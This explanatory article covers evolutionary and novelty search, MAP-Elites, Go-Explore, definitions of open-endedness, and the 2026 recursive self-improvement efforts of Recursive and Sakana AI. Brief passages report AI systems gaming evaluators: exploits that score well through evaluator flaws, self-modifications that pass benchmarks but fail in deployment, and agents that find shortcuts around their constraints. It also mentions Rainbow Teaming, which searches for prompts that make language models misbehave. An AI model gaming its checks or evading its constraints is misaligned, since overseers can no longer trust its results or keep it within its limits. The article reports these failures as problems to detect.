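# Open-endedness and evolutionary search as routes to capable AI, and how the resulting systems are tested

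## What are evolutionary search, gradient-free search and open-endedness?

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods that imitate natural selection. A program keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of them, and uses scores or other criteria to choose which ones to copy next. A candidate can be almost anything a computer can store, such as a delivery schedule, the shape of a wing, the wiring of a neural network, or the text of another program. Engineers have used these methods since the 1960s on problems with no neat mathematical solution. Evolution on Earth produced human intelligence without anyone setting that goal, and a smaller group of researchers hopes to write a search that similarly keeps producing new things, including capable AI.

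### Neural networks and gradients

Most current AI is made by a different method, training a neural network. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large networks have billions of them. The network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for pieces of text, and turns them into other numbers by multiplying and adding. Training means changing the parameters until the outputs are good.

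The usual way to do that is gradient descent. For each parameter, the training program computes the derivative of the error, which is how fast the error would rise or fall if that parameter moved a little. The list of these derivatives is the gradient. The program then shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats.

An example is a network with a single parameter *w* that multiplies its input. If the input is 2, the right answer is 10 and *w* is 3, the output is 6 and the squared error is 16. The derivative of the error with respect to *w* is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, *w* becomes 3 + 0.05 × 16 = 3.8, the output becomes 7.6 and the error drops to 5.76. In a large network, one such calculation gives the direction in which to change each parameter, which is why the method works for billions of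 them.

Reinforcement learning is used for tasks where the system has no right answer to copy and only receives a reward afterwards, such as for winning a game or passing a test. The system tries actions, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Most modern versions still use gradient descent to adjust the network. This works even for chess, which can't itself be differentiated, because the network's probability of choosing each move is a formula that the training program can differentiate.

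A language model is a neural network trained by gradient descent to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of writing, and usually trained further with reinforcement learning. Much of that writing is computer code, so language models can write and alter programs. Researchers now use this ability in evolutionary search.

### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

Suppose a hiker has a bag that holds at most 10 kg and five items to choose from, each with a weight and a value: A (5 kg, 10 points), B (4 kg, 7 points), C (3 kg, 5 points), D (2 kg, 4 points) and E (1 kg, 1 point). A candidate is a string of five digits, with a 1 for each item in the bag and a 0 for each item left out. A program called the evaluator scores each candidate by adding up the points, and gives zero to any bag over the limit. Researchers call this score fitness. The search begins with four random strings.

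| Candidate | Items | Weight | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10001 | A, E | 6 kg | 11 |
| 01100 | B, C | 7 kg | 12 |
| 11100 | A, B, C | 12 kg | 0 |
| 00011 | D, E | 3 kg | 5 |

Selection keeps the two fittest strings, 01100 and 10001, as parents and discards the rest. Crossover cuts both parents after the second digit and swaps their tails, producing the children 10100 and 01001. Mutation then flips one random digit in each child. Suppose the last digit of 10100 flips, giving 10101 (A, C and E, fitness 16), and the first digit of 01001 flips, giving 11001 (A, B and E, fitness 18). The two parents and two children form the new population, from which the next generation starts. Its average fitness is 14.25, up from 7.

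The same example shows how such a search can get stuck. With two parents and one flip per child, it never gets past 18 points, although the best possible bag, 10110 (A, C and D), is worth 19. No string in the population still contains item D, so crossover can't bring it back, and no single flip turns either of the two fittest strings into the best one. Taking E out of 10101 would be a step towards the best string, but it lowers the fitness from 16 to 15, so selection discards the result.

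A larger population or more mutation would solve a problem this small. But *Open-endedness* (Stanley, Lehman and Soros, 2017) describes much the same pattern on real problems, where most evolutionary algorithms run for perhaps a couple of days and then either converge on a solution or get stuck. Even the ones designed for variety eventually stop finding anything new.

### Three separate ideas

"Evolutionary", "gradient-free" and "open-ended" describe different properties that can combine in many ways, though people often use the words interchangeably. An evolutionary search makes new candidates by copying and altering members of a population. A gradient-free search uses only the candidates' scores, never the derivative of the score with respect to their parameters. An open-ended process keeps producing things that an observer finds new and can still learn from, and it typically has no final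 goal at which it could stop.

| Process | Population of altered copies | Gradients | Final goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing the bag by evolution | Yes | No | Yes |
| Trying random bags and keeping the best | No | No | Yes |
| Training a language model to predict text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evolving network designs and training each by gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-play by gradient descent in a rich game | No | Yes | No |
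| A simulated world of competing creatures | Yes | No | No |

Researchers have combined evolution with gradients since at least 1997, when Xin Yao and Yong Liu published EPNet, which evolved the structure of neural networks and also trained them with gradients. Much current work also combines the two, with an outer search that uses only scores and gradient descent that trains the networks inside it.

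Self-play is the less obvious case. A network plays against copies of itself, and gradient descent makes the winning moves more likely. The goal is always to win, but each improvement makes the next opponent harder, so no fixed level of skill is enough. How long this lasts depends on the game. At noughts and crosses, both sides soon play perfectly and every game is a draw. A game in which players can build things and invent tactics leaves far more room for improvement. Stanley and colleagues also think that open-endedness doesn't have to be evolutionary. To them, the human brain seems to have its own open-ended creativity, and a single neural network that generates ideas might have it too.

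Distinguishing these ideas helps in judging criticism of them. Some machine-learning researchers dismiss evolutionary algorithms as inferior optimisers. Stanley and colleagues reply that this misses the point, because evolution is interesting for having invented all of nature, not for hitting a particular target efficiently. That is a fair defence of open-ended search, but it doesn't justify using an evolutionary algorithm to pursue a fixed goal that gradient descent could also reach. In that case, it is right to compare the two methods on speed and the resources they use.

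### A short history

Evolutionary computation took shape in the 1960s. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in Berlin developed evolution strategies for engineering problems, and John Holland in Michigan worked on what became genetic algorithms, which represent candidate solutions as strings and combine them through crossover. Genetic programming later applied evolution to computer programs. In the 1990s several groups took up neuroevolution, the evolution of neural networks, and in 2002 Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published NEAT, an algorithm that starts from small networks and adds neurons and connections over generations.

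Meanwhile, researchers in artificial life built simulated worlds with no problem to solve and watched what evolved in them. In Thomas Ray's Tierra, the creatures were pieces of computer code, while in other worlds they had three-dimensional bodies and fought. Stanley and colleagues write that creatures learned to chase each other or grow faster, but little else that evolved was obviously exciting. Lehman and Stanley then applied the idea of evolving without a set problem outside such worlds. Their method, novelty search, selects candidates only for behaving differently from earlier ones.

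In their 2017 essay, Stanley, Lehman and Lisa Soros called open-endedness a little-known grand challenge on the scale of AI itself. They admitted that nobody had managed to program it, but they were optimistic because they thought a process can be much simpler than its products. A brain has trillions of connections, for example, while the rules of the evolutionary process that produced it may be short. This is plausible, but short rules can still take a very long time to produce results, and evolution on Earth took billions of years.

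### Who pursues this route in 2026

Two companies are pursuing this idea under the name recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that does the research to make the next AI better. The larger is Recursive, also known as Recursive Superintelligence, which has offices in San Francisco and London. According to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026), it came out of secrecy on May 13, 2026 with $650 million in funding at a $4.65 billion valuation. GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, and the investment firm Greycroft led the round, and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD took part. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, runs the company. The other seven founders are Yuandong Tian, Tim Rocktäschel, Alexey Dosovitskiy, Josh Tobin, Caiming Xiong, Tim Shi and Jeff Clune.

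Recursive argues from biology and history that open-ended algorithms are the fastest way to superintelligence. It says that Darwinian and cultural evolution each grow an archive of "interestingly different discoveries", that every innovation builds on earlier ones, and that neither process has a ceiling. At launch, the company had only this argument to support its claim. The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* observed that it had published no concrete technical results.

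Recursive published results within a month. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment, checks the outcome and uses it to choose the next experiment. The system runs many of these threads at once and combines the promising ones. Before counting a gain as real, it checks for lucky runs and for exploits, meaning candidates that score well because of a flaw in the evaluator. Recursive tested the system on three benchmarks.

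| Benchmark | Task | Previous best | Recursive's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Lowest error for a small language model after five minutes of training on one chip | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Shortest time to train a small language model to a set error | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Speed of 235 low-level chip programs, where 1.0 is the estimated optimum | 0.699 | 0.754 |

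On NanoChat, Recursive compared its system with the best entry from a community of several dozen people and hundreds of their AI agents. Recursive removed some minor exploits from that entry and averaged its score over ten independent runs, each with a different seed. The system's error was just under 3 percent lower, which Recursive translates into reaching an earlier quality mark about 1.3 times as fast. In a separate trial, the system started from a deliberately naive design and cut the error from 1.059 to 0.9344, again slightly better than the community's best. Recursive cautions that the language models inside the system may already have contained many of the published tricks, so the trial does not prove that the system rediscovered them independently.

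All three benchmarks have a single number to improve, and Recursive chose them partly because their metrics are clear and their evaluators are easy to harden. The system was therefore pursuing fixed goals in these tests. Its open-ended element is that it keeps many lines of work going and builds on old experiments. The setup was also not entirely gradient-free, since the small language models under test learn by gradient descent. The results are good evidence that automated research can beat strong human-led efforts on well-defined tasks, but they do not test the claim about having no ceiling.

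Recursive got money for larger runs in July, when Amazon (2026) announced a multi-year, $410 million agreement under which Recursive runs its system on Amazon's cloud. Socher said at the time that the system could already "outperform years of human optimization", though its margin on the speedrun was 2.2 seconds.

In October 2026 Recursive released Flint, a free coding model for laptops. Constantin (2026), in *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, reported it as the company's first step towards self-improving superintelligence. Flint has 40 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion of them for each piece of text. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, the automated research system, by now named the Eureka Machine, played a part in nearly every stage. It began with a design of 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, tried other configurations,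 and chose the one with the best projected mix of speed and coding ability. Once the model was trained, the system searched for ways to store the parameters in fewer bits. It compressed the output layer to 4 bits, against common practice, and devised an extra training stage to recover accuracy, which nearly halved the number of training steps compared with the company's baseline method. The compressed model scores within 0.7 points of the 16-bit original.

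Flint is a harder test than the June benchmarks because the pieces had to work together in a usable model. But a team of people and agents built it in under four months, and it is one iteration of the loop. Recursion would require Flint or a successor to improve the research system itself, which Recursive presents as the aim.

Sakana AI, the other company, announced its laboratory for recursive self-improvement in Tokyo in June 2026. Both companies trace back to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Sakana AI developed it in 2025 with researchers at the University of British Columbia, and four of Recursive's employees wrote the paper with Clune, according to GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*.

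While Recursive buys computing power, Sakana AI aims for self-improvement that needs few trials and fits within a national computing budget. Its main example is ShinkaEvolve (2025), a program-evolution system in which a language model writes the altered versions of the code. ShinkaEvolve solved difficult optimisation problems with only 150 samples. In 2024, a language model in a similar loop discovered and wrote DiscoPOP, a method for training language models on preferences. Both systems were built to raise a score. Digital Red Queen (2026), a collaboration with MIT, comes closer to open-endedness because an arms race replaced the final target. Its language models wrote programs that fought one another in Core War, a game between pieces of code.

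Sakana AI also reports failures from its two years of building such systems. Some evolutionary loops drifted from the conditions they were meant for, some self-modifications passed benchmarks but failed in deployment, and some agents found shortcuts around their constraints. The company considers these failures the field's central engineering problem.

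## Why would anyone search for novelty instead of the goal?

An ordinary evolutionary search copies the candidates that come closest to its goal. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that this fails for ambitious goals, because the candidates that eventually lead to success, which they call stepping stones, often look like failures at first. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder the more you pull. To get free, you have to push your fingers further in, which feels like going the wrong way.

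Researchers call a problem deceptive when steps that raise the score lead away from the best solution. The hiker's bag was a small example, since taking out item E lowered the bag's value but brought it closer to the best packing. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that deception gets worse as goals get more ambitious, so closeness to the goal becomes a less useful guide. Their 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, applies the idea to science and invention. The first electronic computers needed vacuum tubes, for example, but the engineers who developed the tubes wanted better radios and telephone lines. They accept that planning works for modest goals, where people already know the steps.

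A standard example is a robot in a maze. The evaluator scores each robot by its straight-line distance from the exit when time runs out. One corridor ends at a wall just short of the exit. A robot that drives into this dead end gets a very good score, and any altered copy that backs out gets a worse one, so selection removes the copy. The real route first leads away from the exit. Robots that take it score badly until they have covered most of it, and the search usually discards them before then.

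### How novelty search works

Novelty search rewards robots for ending up somewhere new rather than for getting near the exit. This requires a behaviour descriptor, a few numbers used to measure how similar two candidates' behaviours are. In the maze, these numbers are the coordinates of the place where the robot stops.

1. Run every new candidate and record its behaviour descriptor.
2. Find its *k* nearest neighbours in the current population and in the archive, a stored collection of past candidates that were unusual in their time.
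3. Average the distances to those neighbours. This is the candidate's novelty score.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Copy and alter the candidates with the highest scores, and start again.

The novelty of candidate *x* is ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × (dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μₖ)), where μ₁, …, μₖ are its *k* nearest neighbours. The program also checks whether any candidate has reached the exit, but uses the result only to stop the search.

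Suppose the exit is at (10, 0), just behind a wall, and six earlier robots stopped at (7, 0), (8, 1), (9, 0), (0, 2), (0, 3) and (3, 2). Two new robots arrive, and *k* is 3.

| New robot | Stops at | Distance to exit | Distances to 3 nearest neighbours | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, in the dead end | (8, 0) | 2.0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| B, on the real route | (0, 6) | 11.7 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 |

A search for the exit would copy A, whereas novelty search copies B. If B's descendants then stop at (0, 5), (1, 6) and (0, 7), the next robot to stop at (0, 6) has B at distance 0 and two other neighbours at distance 1, so it scores only about 0.67. To score well, a robot now has to get further along the route. Without the archive's record of earlier stopping points, the population could drift back to places it had already visited.

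Lehman and Stanley argue that searching for novelty is feasible because very many different networks produce the same behaviour, so the search doesn't have to try them all. For example, many networks would drive a robot into the nearest wall, but those robots all stop in the same place, so only the first few earn much reward. After that, a robot has to steer properly to do anything new.

### The maze and the walking robot

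*Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* (Lehman and Stanley, 2008) tested this on simulated robots controlled by neural networks. The networks evolved under NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and adds connections. The methods differed only in scoring, and one control group chose parents at random. Each method ran 40 times per maze, with up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

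| What the search rewarded | Medium maze solved | Average evaluations needed | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random parents) | 21 of 40 | – | 4 of 40 |

On the hard maze, aiming for the exit was no better than choosing parents at random.

In 2011 they added a harder task, in which a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. The descriptor was the position of the robot's centre of mass at every second. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres when distance was the goal. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, against 6.8 metres for the best robot rewarded for distance. Rewarding distance tended to favour robots that threw themselves forward and fell, and more than 40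 percent of those runs never produced a regular stepping motion.

An obvious objection is that Lehman and Stanley drew the maze themselves, and straight-line distance is a poor way to score it. If the evaluator measured distance along the corridors, the dead end would be far from the exit and the deception would disappear. They reply that you can only write such a score if you already have the map, which means knowing the stepping stones beforehand. That seems right for walking, and more so for harder problems, but the maze still only illustrates deception and doesn't show how common it is.

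### Stepping stones on Picbreeder

Much of the evidence about stepping stones comes from Picbreeder, a website that Stanley's group opened to the public in August 2007. It shows a visitor 15 similar images, each drawn by a small evolving network. The visitor clicks on one they like, and the site breeds variations of it. People can publish the results, and others can evolve them further. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports over 7,500 published images after three years, 88.1 percent of which branched from an earlier image. After seven years, Stanley put the total at almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users.

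The ancestors of a picture often look nothing like it. Stanley was playing with the site in 2007 when a picture of an alien turned into a race car. SPE, a society of petroleum engineers, says this accident changed his life. One of the best-known images, a skull, descends from pictures that resemble a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) took six existing Picbreeder images and had the same algorithm try to evolve each one, scoring candidates by their similarity to the target. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation instead of 15.

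| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Runs that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

Woolley and Stanley argue that a better similarity score would make the problem worse, because it would rate the eye's early ancestors even lower for not looking like an eye.

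The comparison is uneven, though, because the automated search had to produce one particular picture, while Picbreeder's users were happy with any interesting one. Somebody picked out the skull afterwards from thousands of images. Finding something interesting among that many is much more likely than finding a picture chosen in advance. Woolley and Stanley partly accept this. They say that even a person would be unlikely to breed the skull again from scratch, and that the real result is the steady supply of interesting images. "Once, after all, is enough for nature", they write. That is a good reason not to judge an open-ended search by whether it can repeat itself, but it doesn't help someone who wants a particular picture.

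Hindsight affects the stepping stones too, because the site's statistics leave out the lineages that users abandoned, and nobody knows how many odd-looking images led nowhere. The ratings are more informative. About a tenth of the images were in the top-rated category, and Secretan and colleagues found that each of these had 0.37 top-rated children on average, about four times the 0.09 for images in general. Present quality was therefore a useful guide. But since each branched image has a single parent, this implies that only about 37 percent of the top-rated images had a top-rated parent, so a search that bred only from top-rated images would have missed most of them.

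### What counts as different?

Novelty search has no goal, but a person has to choose the behaviour descriptor, and that choice can bring back some of the goal. In the maze task, for example, the robot has to reach a certain position, and the descriptor is the robot's position, so a robot gets no credit for spinning in an unusual pattern. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) calls describing behaviour the most challenging part of the method.

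Lehman and Stanley tested how much the choice of descriptor matters by repeating the hard maze with other descriptors. With 200 positions sampled along the robot's path (400 numbers), novelty search still found the exit about as fast. With a crude 4-by-4 grid, it took around three times as long. When the only descriptor was the robot's distance from the exit, it succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in quite different parts of the maze then counted as the same. So the descriptor doesn't need fine tuning, but it has to distinguish the places that matter. The designer gives the search real help by deciding that position matters, but I think "smuggling" is too strong a word for this, since the designer doesn't decide which position is good.

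Novelty search can also fail when there are too many ways to be different. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could drive off into an empty plain. A robot's behavior could then count as new just because it stopped a little further out. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs. Rewarding closeness to the exit did no better, with 2 of 100, so switching back to the goal does not necessarily help.

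*Particle Swarm Optimization based on Novelty Search* (2022) reports that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of behaviours. This works much better than randomly sampling networks, most of which drive the robot into the nearest wall. But the chance of finding the goal then depends on the size of the behaviour space. If a maze has 100 squares, about one sample in 100 lands on the exit. If the robot can also reach 9,900 squares outside the maze, about one in 10,000 does. As a remedy, Lehman and Stanley suggest a minimal criterion, a basic test that every candidate must pass to stay in the search, much as natural selection removes organisms that can't reproduce.

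Many useful goals are not very deceptive. For example, gradient descent lowers a language model's prediction error over a long series of small steps, and the model gains many other abilities in the process. Even where novelty helps, it may only help early. In *Novelty search employed into the development of cancer treatment simulations* (2020), adding novelty to the score gave better treatments in the first steps, but a simple genetic algorithm overtook the mixture within ten steps. Lehman and Stanley admit that novelty search does not reward refining a solution once it has found one, and they warn against concluding that it is "better" than searching for a goal.

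### Quality diversity and MAP-Elites

The natural compromise is to reward both novelty and fitness. *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Selection* (2018) lists several ways to do this, such as adding the two together, or searching for novelty first and improving the results afterwards. The most influential approach is quality diversity, which searches for a large set of candidates that behave differently and are each good for their kind. In 2011, Lehman and Stanley proposed an early version in which candidates compete only with others that behave similarly.

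*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) simplified this into MAP-Elites, now the standard method. The user picks a fitness score and a few descriptors, then divides each descriptor's range into intervals to form a grid. The program fills part of the grid with random candidates and then repeats four steps.

1. Pick a filled cell at random and copy the candidate in it.
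2. Mutate the copy.
3. Measure the copy's fitness and descriptors, and find the cell it belongs to.
4. Put it there if the cell is empty or if it beats the current occupant. Otherwise throw it away.

Here is a small grid for walking robots, where fitness is speed in centimetres per second.

| | Short | Medium height | Tall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 31 | 44 | empty |
| Medium weight | 27 | 52 | 38 |
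| Heavy | 12 | 19 | empty |

Say the program copies the short, heavy robot and a mutation lengthens the copy's legs. The copy is heavy and of medium height, and it walks at 23, so it replaces the robot in that cell, which walked at 19. Next, a copy of the light robot of medium height turns out tall and walks at only 9. It is now the slowest robot in the grid, but it stays because its cell was empty. Then a copy of the fastest robot lands in its parent's cell with a speed of 50. The program discards it because its parent is faster, even though it is faster than every other robot in the grid. The slow, tall robot may be a stepping stone, but the near-duplicate probably won't be.

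Mouret and Clune tried this on small networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, with wiring cost and modularity as descriptors. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm did, and with better networks. Its best network was also better, even though the ordinary algorithm optimised only for that. When they traced the ancestors of four good networks, the lineages had often passed through distant parts of the grid. This was a preliminary draft whose experiments they planned to redo. The retina problem is also known to be deceptive, which favours methods like MAP-Elites.

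### Damaged robots and Atari games

Storing a variety of solutions also helps when circumstances change. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014; later published in *Nature*) gave a six-legged robot a large repertoire of gaits. The descriptor was the share of time each leg touches the ground, divided into five levels per leg, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Before the robot walked, the search filled about 13,000 of these cells in simulation.

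When the robot is damaged and slows down, it tries the gait with the highest predicted speed. It measures the real speed, corrects its predictions for that gait and similar ones, and picks again. It stops when a gait reaches at least 90 percent of the highest speed it still predicts for any other gait. With one leg missing, the robot found a gait that moved at 0.21 metres per second, while the standard hand-designed gait reached 0.04. Over four kinds of damage, it typically needed eight trials and about a minute. The results were similar with six descriptors drawn at random from a list of 63, which is some of the best evidence that the descriptor needn't contain the answer.

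Go-Explore applied the idea of an archive to reinforcement learning. It was tested on Atari games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to get past a long series of traps before earning any points. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) argues that earlier algorithms failed because they did not retain the routes back to promising places, or because their random exploration kept them from getting there. Go-Explore stores the places it has reached, chooses one, returns to it, and only then explores with random moves. It shrinks each screen image, treats those that then look alike as the same place, and keeps the best route to each place. Afterwards it trains a network on these routes, with random disturbances added, so that the network can cope when the game doesn't go exactly as before.

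| Game | Best earlier algorithm | Average human | Go-Explore | Go-Explore with hand-made cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 11,618 | 4,753 | 43,791 | 1,731,645 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 6,463 | 6,954 | 102,571 |

The hand-made cells used the player's room and coordinates, and for Montezuma's Revenge also the level and the keys. In that game they raised the score about 40-fold, to above the human world record of 1.2 million. A good description of what counts as different evidently helped a great deal. The first version, in *Go-Explore* (2019), had needed such knowledge to score any points in Pitfall.

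Go-Explore has a large advantage over a player because it can return to a place by loading a saved state of the game. Since the real world has no saved states, Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version in which a trained network finds the way back. In 2024 Cong Lu, Shengran Hu and Jeff Clune extended Go-Explore by using a language model to judge which places were worth returning to.

### Quality diversity in 2025 and 2026

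Researchers now use MAP-Elites for much more than robots. *DéjàQ* (2026) uses it to evolve training questions for a language model, Rainbow Teaming uses it to find prompts that make language models misbehave, and several program-evolution systems keep similar archives of code. *DEI* (2026) evolves programs that fight each other in Core War, sorting them by how much of the memory they touch and by a combination of their length and lifespan. Because fitness changes during the search, *DEI* evaluates the programs on a held-out test against human-written opponents.

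Much recent work tries to fix weaknesses of the grid. *Uncovering the Generative Landscape of Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the grid becomes inefficient as descriptors are added. With ten steps per descriptor, two descriptors make 100 cells and six make a million. Dominated Novelty Search, which Ryan Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues published in 2025, uses no grid. It scores a candidate by its average distance to the nearest fitter candidates, so a weak candidate survives only if it is far from anything better. Other work targets mutation. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) notes that MAP-Elites mutates equally in every direction, regardless of which directions have worked before, while a variant, CMA-ME, learns from past improvements. *From Admission to Retention* (2026) is about predicting which offspring will last in the archive, since a candidate that wins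 a cell may soon lose it.

In most cases, people still choose the descriptors. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) describes them as set by expert users. For robot arms, *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) calls the choice of success condition, fitness and descriptor the main difficulty, and samples many combinations instead of asking an expert for one. The choice of descriptors limits what a search can discover, because the search can't preserve differences that the descriptors don't capture. In a grid of heights and weights, a robot that crawls and a robot that hops can land in the same cell, and the search keeps only the faster one.

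## What makes a process open-ended, and can it be measured?

So far, an open-ended process has meant one that keeps producing things an observer finds new and can still learn from. Researchers have proposed many stricter definitions. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) lists several and calls it an open challenge to develop a theory that translates easily into measurements. Much recent work starts from a definition that Hughes, Dennis and colleagues proposed in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) to support the claim in the paper's title.

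### Novelty and learnability

A system produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃, …, such as images, programs or scientific papers. An observer uses a statistical model to predict later artifacts from the ones seen so far, and a loss measures how wrong the predictions are. ℓ(t, T) is the loss when an observer who has seen the first *t* artifacts predicts artifact *T*, and E[…] is its expected value. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold.

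- **Novelty:** for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T′* > *T* with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at any point, there is always something further ahead that is harder to predict.
- **Learnability:** for every *T* and all *t* < *t′* < *T*, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the sequence makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research student who reads another laboratory's papers in order. Here are some invented losses for the student.

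| Papers read | Loss on paper 4 | Loss on paper 5 | Loss on paper 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The losses rise along each row, so later papers are more surprising to a student who has read a fixed amount. They fall down each column, so the same paper is less surprising to a student who has read more. The laboratory would be open-ended without limit only if both patterns continued forever.

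Two examples of a noisy television show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. The first television shows uniform random noise. The observer gradually learns how often each brightness occurs, which lowers the loss, but at any moment every future frame is equally hard to predict. Each row of the table would repeat a single number, so the novelty condition fails. On the second television, someone keeps switching to a random channel with its own pattern of noise. A new channel can always surprise the observer, but the old channels don't help to predict it. The learnability condition fails here because each column would repeat a single number.

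The learnability condition is very strict as written, since one irrelevant paper would violate it. Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which the loss may rise with a small probability. The novelty condition requires the loss to keep rising but sets no minimum size for the increases. Losses of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on would satisfy it, although hardly anyone would notice the later increases.

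The definition does not mention interestingness, because the observer's choice of loss determines what counts as interesting. The student, for example, tries to predict a paper's method and ignores its font. But the observer must fix the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, the student could invent a line of research without reading the papers and call the laboratory open-ended on that basis.

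### The observer and the time limit

The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. For example, a student of engineering finds the designs of a machine that keeps designing aircraft both new and instructive, but a mouse can't learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace may find nothing new in them.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered Go by playing against itself, as open-ended for human experts. It found winning moves that professionals thought unlikely, and people improved by studying its play. It wouldn't be open-ended for an oracle that knew perfect play, which would never be surprised, or for an average player, who would at some point be unable to learn from such unusual games. Novelty and learnability don't guarantee that a system has explored everything. Other researchers found strategies that beat copies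 of AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

The definition also accounts for observers' limited time by setting a horizon τ. A system is finitely open-ended if both conditions hold up to τ, and infinitely open-ended if they hold however large τ becomes. By this standard, AdA, an agent that learned from an automatically chosen series of tasks, was open-ended for about a month. Someone reading ever harder Wikipedia articles might find them open-ended until their memory was full. They would then start to forget earlier material, for instance what a derivative is, and find the article on the chain rule harder to follow.

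Hughes and colleagues conclude that a language model trained on fixed data isn't open-ended for any observer who can model that data, because its outputs eventually stop surprising that observer. They concede that the argument weakens once a company retrains the model on new data or gives it new material in its prompt. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) accordingly places language models with added memory on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended agents.

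### Other definitions

In 2014 Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley listed four conditions that an evolving system must meet to be open-ended. The conditions concern how the system works rather than what it produces.

1. Individuals have to meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
2. The evolution of new individuals creates new ways to meet that criterion, as trees did for animals that live on trees.
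3. Individuals decide for themselves how to interact with the world.
4. The way the system encodes individuals doesn't limit how complex they can become.

An advantage of these four conditions is that a designer can largely check them before running a system. But they are only necessary, so a system could meet all four and still stall, and they apply only to evolution. Hughes and colleagues describe learnability as a generalisation of the minimal criterion. The connection is weak, because whether an organism can reproduce has little to do with whether an observer can predict it.

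Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, require only novelty. They call a process open-ended for an observer if, at any time, it will later produce something the observer considers new. They acknowledge that this includes trivial processes, such as counting upwards forever or a robot aiming for speeds ever closer to its maximum. To exclude these, they suggest a more demanding observer or a process that also invents new kinds of goals. The definition by Hughes and colleagues excludes counting more directly, because an observer who has worked out the rule can predict every later number.

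Another approach replaces the observer with a measure of complexity. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) defines a system as open-ended if it always goes on to produce something more complex and its complexity never drops significantly. The difficulty is then choosing the measure. Some standard measures rate random noise as highly complex, but several of the paper's results require one that rates random numbers as simple.

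A more recent objection is that a system can keep producing novel and learnable things without getting better at anything. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) therefore bases its definition on how much an agent has to know to do well. It studies bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks an action and receives a reward. The bit-equivalent of a reward level is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to reach that level on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep the bit-equivalent of its reward growing in proportion to time.

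A choice among eight slot machines can't be open-ended, because it takes only 3 bits to name the best one. Infinitely many machines aren't enough either if their payouts are independent draws from the same distribution, since the useful information then grows no faster than the logarithm of time. Zhu and Van Roy's open-ended example amounts to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value. The reward is the sum of the values of the switches that are on, plus noise. The values average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about one switch in six is worth turning on.

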